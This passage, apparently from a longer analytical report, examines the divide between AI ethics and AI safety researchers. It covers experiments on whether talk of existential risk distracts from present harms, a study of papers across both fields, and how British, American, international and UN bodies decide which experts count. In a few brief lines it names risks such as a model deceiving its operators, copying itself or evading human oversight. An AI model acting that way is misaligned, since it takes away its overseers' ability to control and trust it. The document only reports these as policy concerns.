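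Häggström found that demands for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers, though he had expected the two sides to accuse each other about equally when he began his essay. He found little from the safety side beyond Hinton's comparison and an occasional snide remark from Yudkowsky. He says that safety researchers almost never complain to him about the work ethics researchers do, only about being told to stop talking.

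This count of the complaints is a poor measure of exclusion, though it may be accurate. Safety researchers had their own forums and donors, so they could leave bias out of their field without asking anyone to be quiet. Ethics researchers who thought safety was taking attention from their work had to object in public.

### Does existential risk distract from present harm?

The most common complaint is that talk of extinction diverts talent, money and attention from harms that already affect people, especially marginalised people. Roytburg and Miller call this the "Distraction Argument" and the feared result "deferred justice", in which people put off fairness until they have dealt with a speculative danger.

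The worry is older than the disputes of 2023. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a set of interviews from 2022, one participant from the arts and humanities said that Bostrom and Tegmark had filled their books with "wonderful stories" that make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk. The worry became much more common after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Nature told people in an editorial to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its verdict that fearmongering about existential risks is "not constructive". Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

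Whether one subject crowds out another depends partly on whether the total amount of attention is fixed. Häggström points out that growing interest in AI safety could make people take all of AI's effects more seriously, and some of the extra attention could go to ethics. Suppose that newspapers print 100 articles a month about harm from AI, 60 of them about present harm. After a wave of interest in extinction, they print 180, 72 of them about present harm. The share about present harm has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent, but there are 12 more articles about it. Coverage of present harm grows whenever the total grows by a larger factor than its share shrinks.

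The distraction claim could be true for advisory panels even if it is false for newspapers, because a panel has a fixed number of seats. If the share of ethics researchers on a ten-member panel falls from 60 to 40 per cent, two of them lose their places.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. A control group read no headlines. Everyone else read five news headlines, with opening lines, about either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

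Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The p-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons, and values below 0.05 usually count as statistically significant.

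| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability to cause them** | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| **Likelihood within ten years** | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| **Impact if they happen** | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

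If existential risk distracted people, these changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one is significant. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, just misses the usual threshold for significance and is what the critics would predict. The third study, which was larger, didn't replicate this fall. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be surprising. However, the second study differed from the third in that half of its participants were British and each person rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them.

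This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which reading about doomsday makes people stop caring about bias. Participants in every group of the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But the experiments leave out much of what ethics researchers complain about. Participants read one set of headlines, while the critics object to years of coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as a serious concern, whereas a foundation has to divide a budget and a legislature has limited time. A person can stay just as worried about biased hiring while an official gives the last place on a panel to someone who studies extinction. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present problems.

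There is less evidence about money and official attention. Häggström cites Erich Grunewald, who looked at several indirect measures of the attention and resources going to AI ethics after the spring of 2023. Most suggest that ethics gained during the rest of that year. But interest in all AI topics rose after ChatGPT, and nobody knows how much ethics would have gained if fewer people had talked about extinction. A fair test would compare funders or agencies that took up existential risk with similar ones that didn't.

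### How much of the conflict is misunderstanding?

Häggström thinks the conflict centres on the idea of a fixed pool of attention and resources, and that if there has to be a fight, ethics and safety researchers should be on the same side against the accelerationists. In the 2024 draft, he quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who made a similar appeal after users got ChatGPT to produce racist slurs and drug recipes. Alexander argued that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it have the same problem, because AI companies can't control their products.

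Häggström describes two other possible alliances. In a June 2023 public debate on whether AI poses an existential risk, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom he counts as an AI ethicist, sided with the accelerationist Yann LeCun against Bengio and Tegmark. Torres groups safety researchers with accelerationists because both have roots in the TESCREAL movements. Each pairing makes sense for a different question. Ethics researchers who doubt that AI could cause extinction agree with LeCun on that point and with many safety researchers on regulation.

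The idea that ethics and safety compete for a fixed pool of public attention may well be a misunderstanding. But Häggström also says that a core issue is whether existential risk is real, and a funder can't settle that factual disagreement by clearing up misunderstandings. If Whittaker is right that the risk is a ghost story, money spent on it is wasted even when ethics loses nothing, but if Häggström is right that AI could kill everyone within years, ignoring it would be reckless.

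His explanation for ethics researchers' scepticism is less convincing. He says they rarely give good reasons for dismissing existential risk, so he looks for psychological explanations, and he admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay. He suggests, for example, that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to make sense of a catastrophe that kills everyone equally. Yet Raji and her colleagues did give a reason, arguing that fears of losing control assume that the products work. Newer models have weakened that argument, but it is about technology, and critics can answer it without guessing at motives.

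Häggström is more persuasive when he criticises his own side. Many safety researchers have defended their work by appealing to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He used to make this argument and still thinks it is valid. But he now finds it unnecessarily roundabout and worries that it makes the danger sound remote, so he would rather tell people that they and their families could die.

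### Most papers ignore the other field

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, had assumed that AI ethics and AI safety were more or less the same. He soon reported that the two communities "despise each other". This hostility is much less apparent in research papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read 3,536 papers, about half from each field, and give each of them two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions. The integration score measures how far it combines the concerns of both. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high produces four modes of engagement:

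| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Radical confrontation** | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| **Disengagement** | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| **Compartmentalised coexistence** | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| **Critical bridging** | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Overall, 95.4 per cent of the papers fall under disengagement. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and most of the rest mention it only in passing. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright, which fits Häggström's impression. But only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers do so, out of more than 1,700 in each field.

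The names of the modes are stronger than the scores justify. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the scores can't show whether an omission is deliberate, and a paper about gender bias in translation has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. At the other extreme, a polite and detailed critique can count as radical confrontation if it stays within its own field's way of thinking. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh illustrate confrontation with Raji and colleagues' paper, which is critical but is mostly evidence about failed products.

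The classification is uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was at first 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is moderate at best. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures are less independent because they had by then seen the model's answers.

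Errors like these could easily change the small categories, but probably not the main result. The check included 100 randomly chosen papers that the model had classed as disengaged. Even if the model classed all 100 correctly, its true error rate among such papers could be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, about 100 more papers would engage with the other field, in addition to the 163 already found, but the share of disengaged papers would still be over 92 per cent.

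A more serious limitation is that people often argue outside research papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their data may miss debates on social media, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Gebru's essay in Wired and Hinton's interviews aren't research papers either. The study may also exaggerate the difference between the fields, because FAccT publishes criticism of AI research as research, while safety researchers can quickly post criticism of AI ethics on a forum. The figures show that a typical researcher ignores the other field in print, but a few prominent people could still be in a loud dispute.

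All four modes have their uses, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. Confrontation can expose who decides what counts as "real" safety or "serious" ethics, but it can also turn into personal attacks. Disengagement lets people get on with technical work but leaves caricatures unchallenged. Coexistence can let the fields present a united front to regulators while problems that fall between them go unstudied. Bridging means mapping disagreements openly and working together where possible, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend this mode for shared research problems.

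### Attempts to join the groups

Some researchers have tried to bring the fields together. In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson called for a "sociotechnical" approach to safety, which would study AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. They argued that technologists alone shouldn't decide which risks count. Bristow and colleagues advised individuals on how to keep disagreements about AI from becoming a conflict between two camps.

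Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not make sociotechnical safety a separate category because they found it unclear what the term means in practice and how such work differs from other AI safety research. Their scheme therefore omits a category that seems to fit someone like the hiring auditor. They also found that the share of coexistence papers was about twice as large in safety as in ethics, and suggest that this may reflect calls for a sociotechnical approach without a deeper use of ideas from ethics.

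The fields overlap most often on whose values AI should follow. Moral reasoning is a subject of 31 per cent of the bridging papers, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged ones. A typical bridging paper might be about whose preferences to use in a safety method that trains a model on human preferences. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack, but a fifth of the disengaged papers do. Anyone looking for people who bridge the fields will therefore find more who work on values than on model security.

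One neglected problem could interest researchers on both sides. A system that seems safe on its own may be dangerous when many copies are in use, because the copies can fail in the same way or act together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers on this subject across the two fields. The hiring auditor would recognise a version of the problem. An applicant rejected by one biased program can try another employer, but that won't help if every employer uses the same program.

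The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both fields in its name. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a recent effort to build a mixed community, and suggest that joint doctoral programmes and shared peer-review standards might also help. But they doubt that all bridging is desirable, since separate communities can pursue independent ideas that a forced compromise would weaken.

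IASEAI's conference is a convenient place for a compiler to find people from both fields, as it was for Bo and colleagues, but it probably attracts people who are comfortable with both labels. Researchers who share Gebru's view of AI safety may stay away, as may safety researchers who think bias is someone else's subject. A survey of attendees is therefore likely to make the two fields look closer than they are.

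## Whom governments and international panels count as experts

A government has to decide what AI safety covers whenever it sets up an institute or appoints a panel, even though researchers can leave that question open for years. Officials decide by writing a remit, which determines whose knowledge the new body needs. They seldom rule directly on whether ethics researchers are experts.

### How Britain's institute stopped working on bias

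The United Kingdom launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of an international summit at Bletchley Park. In a press release, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, officials promised research on "all the risks", from social harms such as bias to humanity losing control of AI. The science and technology department gave more detail in a policy paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute would evaluate advanced AI in four areas:

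- dual-use capabilities, which could help people commit cybercrime or acquire weapons;
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination and harm to privacy;
- system safety and security, meaning how well safeguards stand up to attack;
- loss of control, for example if a model deceives its operators or copies itself.

For societal impacts, DSIT planned to build on the work of British organisations such as Responsible AI UK and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects people and society. In doing so, it applied the wide boundary in practice. The hiring auditor's skills fitted the second area, if she was willing to test the most advanced models as well as ordinary recruitment software.

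On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in a new government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle said its work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, which is hard to reconcile with the four areas of 2023. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, notes that the institute had looked at how AI might reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on such topics.

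Kyle (2025) gave his reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He argued that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, and that his department was already dealing with bias in other ways. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's efforts to ensure that businesses adopt AI responsibly.

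Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had objected on the day of the announcement. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said the government risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed after promising to tackle them through the agency. He also warned that scandals like those over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain could turn the public against AI.

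Kyle's letter partly answers Birtwistle by naming the programmes that would deal with bias. Dividing the work this way is reasonable if each side has what it needs. The institute's main asset is early access to unreleased models, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, explain that it has no legal power to demand this access and relies on the goodwill of AI companies. Those companies are unlikely to give a grant programme the same access. The auditor might therefore have funding to study bias but have to wait until a model is on sale, while a colleague at the institute tests it for cyberattacks weeks earlier. The institute is also now part of the Cabinet Office, so it no longer shares a department with the programmes Kyle named.

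Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, focused on the UK AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory rather than on bias, the concern that might have been expected from AI Now. She warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could lead to AI systems being judged safe before they were ready for military use, and called for safety evaluations insulated from partnerships with industry. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic the same day. Many safety researchers share her worry that security testing might not be rigorous enough.

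The new remit still covered some research on society. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* includes "societal resilience" and "human influence", which covers manipulation and persuasion, among its six risk areas, and the institute says it has hired experts in social science. In June 2026 it was still advertising for an engineer to work on societal impacts. The institute therefore counts a psychologist who measures how chatbots change people's minds as an expert, but not someone who measures whether chatbots favour men.

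Loss of control also stayed within the institute's remit. Kyle's letter cites the risk that harm may come "from the models themselves", and one of the six areas covers autonomous systems, though Meyer thought at first that the institute had dropped the subject. By October 2026 loss of control was a government priority. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announces plans for incidents in which AI agents evade human oversight. Britain has thus moved from a wide boundary to one close to the narrow boundary.

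### How the United States dropped both labels

The American government also set up an AI safety institute in 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Alongside it, NIST created a consortium of companies, universities and non-profits to develop ways of measuring and testing AI. In its call for members, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST asked for expertise in at least one of 17 areas. The version of the call on NIST's website in October 2026 lists 11.

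| Change since 2023 | Areas of expertise |
|---|---|
| **Removed** | AI safety; AI fairness; responsible AI; trustworthy AI; socio-technical methodologies; red teaming; human–AI teaming and interaction |
| **Added** | Security vulnerabilities |
| **Kept** | Data and documentation; measurement; governance; system design; deployment; testing and evaluation; explainability and interpretability; workforce skills; psychometrics; economic analysis |

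NIST has also replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" throughout the list. The phrase here means AI, including ordinary systems, not the far more capable machine Bostrom describes.

Removing "AI safety" and "AI fairness" took away the labels of both communities. None of the three boundaries predicts this, because under each one, a body concerned with AI risk would want at least one of the communities. The consortium now organises its work around measurement, security and the adoption of American technology.

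Members of both communities can still get in by describing their skills differently. The hiring auditor could apply as a specialist in testing and evaluation, and a researcher who looks for deception inside models could apply under interpretability. The words "safety" and "fairness" no longer appear in the list of expected skills, but that doesn't show that everyone who does such work has left.

The change followed a shift in what the government meant by bias. Whitford (2025) reported in April that President Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. In July, according to Michigan Public (2025), Trump signed an order against government purchases of AI from companies whose chatbots display partisan bias. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as examples of such bias and calls them part of "an existential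 threat to reliable AI". Trump said the government would deal only with AI that pursues truth and fairness. If a fairness researcher recommends changing a model so that it stops rejecting qualified women, officials could regard that change as bias.

The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complains that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would study "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Specialists in those subjects are as welcome as before, including those who fear that AI will help terrorists. Someone who studies how a future system might escape control has a harder case to make, because that risk is hard to demonstrate in advance.

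On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium too and gave it six task groups. NIST's description of one, "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, but doesn't mention discrimination. The title sounds more relevant to ethics researchers than that, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* summarises the group's subject as the bias and limitations of generative tools. The group works with IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, and aims to help analysts use language models with confidence. The group that will develop tools for assessing the "risks and impacts" of AI looks more promising for the auditor, though its title doesn't mention bias.

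Membership in the consortium is weak evidence of influence. More than 280 organisations had joined by 2026, but FedScoop notes that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. Someone who sampled from the membership list would get a large and varied group of organisations but would not know which had affected any standard.

### What the International AI Safety Report covers

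The governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by Yoshua Bengio. It is AI's closest equivalent to the reports of the UN's climate panel, and readers often treat its list of contributors as an official list of AI risk experts.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) drew on people from both communities. Its contributors included Deborah Raji, who led the study of failed AI products; Hoda Heidari, a fairness researcher; Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who have criticised exaggerated claims about AI; and Alondra Nelson.

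Roytburg and Miller, who found that safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own fields, say the report largely neglects bias. This seems unfair to the editions published before they wrote in December 2025. The summary of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists biased outputs among the harms AI was already causing, alongside deepfakes and scams, and includes methods for reducing bias among the technical remedies. The January 2025 edition also covered bias, along with privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Roytburg and Miller could still argue that these subjects deserved more space.

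The charge fits the next edition much better. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a footnote to *International AI Safety Report 2026* that its narrower scope leaves out all four of those subjects. The chapter on risks runs to about 51 pages, and none of its eight sections is about bias. Loss of control gets eight pages, the effects on jobs five, and threats to human autonomy seven. The section on AI-generated content also covers sexual images made without the subject's consent, one of the harms that Margaret Mitchell accused Hinton of skipping. The 2026 edition therefore covers some of the ethics researchers' concerns, though not the auditor's.

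Bengio and colleagues say they now concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leave fairness, accountability and human rights to other assessments. This rule is clear, and better than claiming to cover everything, but they don't seem to apply it very strictly. They kept a section on reliability, although older and simpler systems also make mistakes. If unreliable answers become a new risk when an AI agent acts on them without supervision, the same argument applies to biased answers.

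A report of this kind also depends on the available research. Silva and Oduro found that AI safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers over the six years they studied, overtaking ethics. None of the safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. Even a conscientious panel could have nothing to report about racial discrimination if it summarised only the safety literature.

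### Who had control over the text

Three of the five people named above contributed again in 2026, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan and Nelson as senior advisers. Raji and Heidari are not listed, but the list includes others whom a compiler might count as ethics researchers, such as Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who joined the writing group. From the names alone, the panel looks about as mixed as before, but bias no longer appears in the contents.

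The contributors' roles help to explain how this could happen.

| Role in 2026 | Number | Control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Chair** | 1 | Ultimate responsibility for the report |
| **Writers**, including lead writers and chapter leads | 33 | Full discretion over the content, together with the chair |
| **Senior advisers** | 24 | Comments on a draft |
| **Expert Advisory Panel** | Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations | Technical feedback only |

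An adviser can point out a weak argument in the section on loss of control, but has much less influence over how the report treats bias if the outline has no section on it. People who want to affect a report like this therefore need to take part when its scope is discussed, and a list of contributors doesn't show who did. Bengio refers only to "extensive consultation" on the narrower scope.

Reviewers sometimes change the text. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, an Irish participant named Seoighe recalls that Ireland objected to early drafts because they said too little about human rights, and that later versions addressed this. He adds that Susan Leavy, an Irish AI ethicist, joined the core writing group. His account is better evidence of influence than a name on a list because it includes both an objection and a change that followed. But it comes from only one participant, who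 describes the reference to individual rights as a small part of the report. Leavy was a senior adviser in 2026, so she had less control over that edition than a writer did.

The secretariat, which organises the work, is another possible source of influence. Nine of its 14 members in 2026 came from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had dropped its own work on bias a year earlier. That is a reason to ask how the scope was chosen, but it is not evidence that the institute chose it. The UK government (2025) says that neither governments nor companies influenced the content of the 2025 edition, and Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 writing team as independent.

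Being listed as a contributor doesn't imply agreement with the report either. Bengio and colleagues caution that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it, so citing it as proof that Narayanan and Hinton agree about loss of control would go beyond what either has endorsed.

### The United Nations panel

Bengio and colleagues expect the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to cover the broader concerns. The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create the panel. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general recommends them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them.

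The selection rules are stricter about nationality than about field. No more than two members can have the same nationality, so the panel must include at least 20 nationalities. Candidates need expertise in AI or a related field, and the secretary-general has to consider the balance of disciplines, but the rules don't reserve seats for either safety or ethics researchers. The mix of the two therefore depends heavily on who applies and whom the secretary-general prefers.

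The panel has a wider remit than any other body described here, because it covers AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks. An expert on discrimination can therefore qualify without showing that discrimination is a safety problem. The panel's name also omits the word "safety", which may matter to researchers who reject the label. But a member may be an authority on AI in farming or medicine and know little about any of the harms that the two communities study, so someone compiling a list of AI risk experts can't simply copy the membership list.

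The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites it alongside the International AI Safety Report, which is consistent with the two being complementary. But this division of labour works only if the UN panel examines bias in as much depth as Bengio's team examines loss of control, which will be difficult for 40 members who have to cover all of AI.

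### Coding a panel of ten

Counting the ethics researchers on a panel requires classifying its members, using much the same rules as for compiling a list of experts. One rule counts members who have published at FAccT or AIES. Another applies Roytburg and Miller's keyword method to papers from their twelve conferences and counts only pure ethics authors. A third counts those who say, when asked, that they work on AI ethics.

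| Member | Venue | Publications | Self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiring auditor** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Safety researcher with one FAccT paper on audits** | Yes | No, mixed | No |
| **Existential risk researcher who published at AIES** | Yes | No, safety | No |
| **Linguist who measures gender bias in translation** | No | Yes | No |
| **Lawyer who studies discrimination by algorithms** | No | No, only in law journals | Yes |
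| **Sociologist who interviews data workers** | No | No, only in books | Yes |
| **Former official who drafted rules on automated decisions** | No | No papers | Yes, and on safety |
| **Two other safety researchers and a biologist** | No | No | No |
| **Ethics researchers** | **3** | **2** | **4** |

The count doubles from the second rule to the third, and who qualifies changes even more. Only the auditor qualifies under all three rules, while seven of the ten members qualify under at least one. Two people using different rules could therefore justify describing the same panel as dominated by safety researchers or as fairly balanced.

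The 2026 report's contributors include safety researchers who count as ethicists under the venue rule. Ben Bucknall, who led one of its chapters, published his paper on existential risk at AIES. Stephen Casper, a member of the writing group who works mainly on making AI models safer, was the lead author of "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits", which appeared at FAccT in 2024. The venue rule would also count his co-author Max Tegmark as an ethics researcher, although Tegmark has said that other issues no longer matter once everyone is dead.

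Each member's role is also worth recording. Suppose that five members of the invented panel write its report: the auditor, the two safety researchers who have published at FAccT or AIES, and the two who haven't. The other five only comment on drafts. Three of the writers count as ethics researchers by venue, but only the auditor does by self-description, since the lawyer, the sociologist and the former official are among those who only comment.
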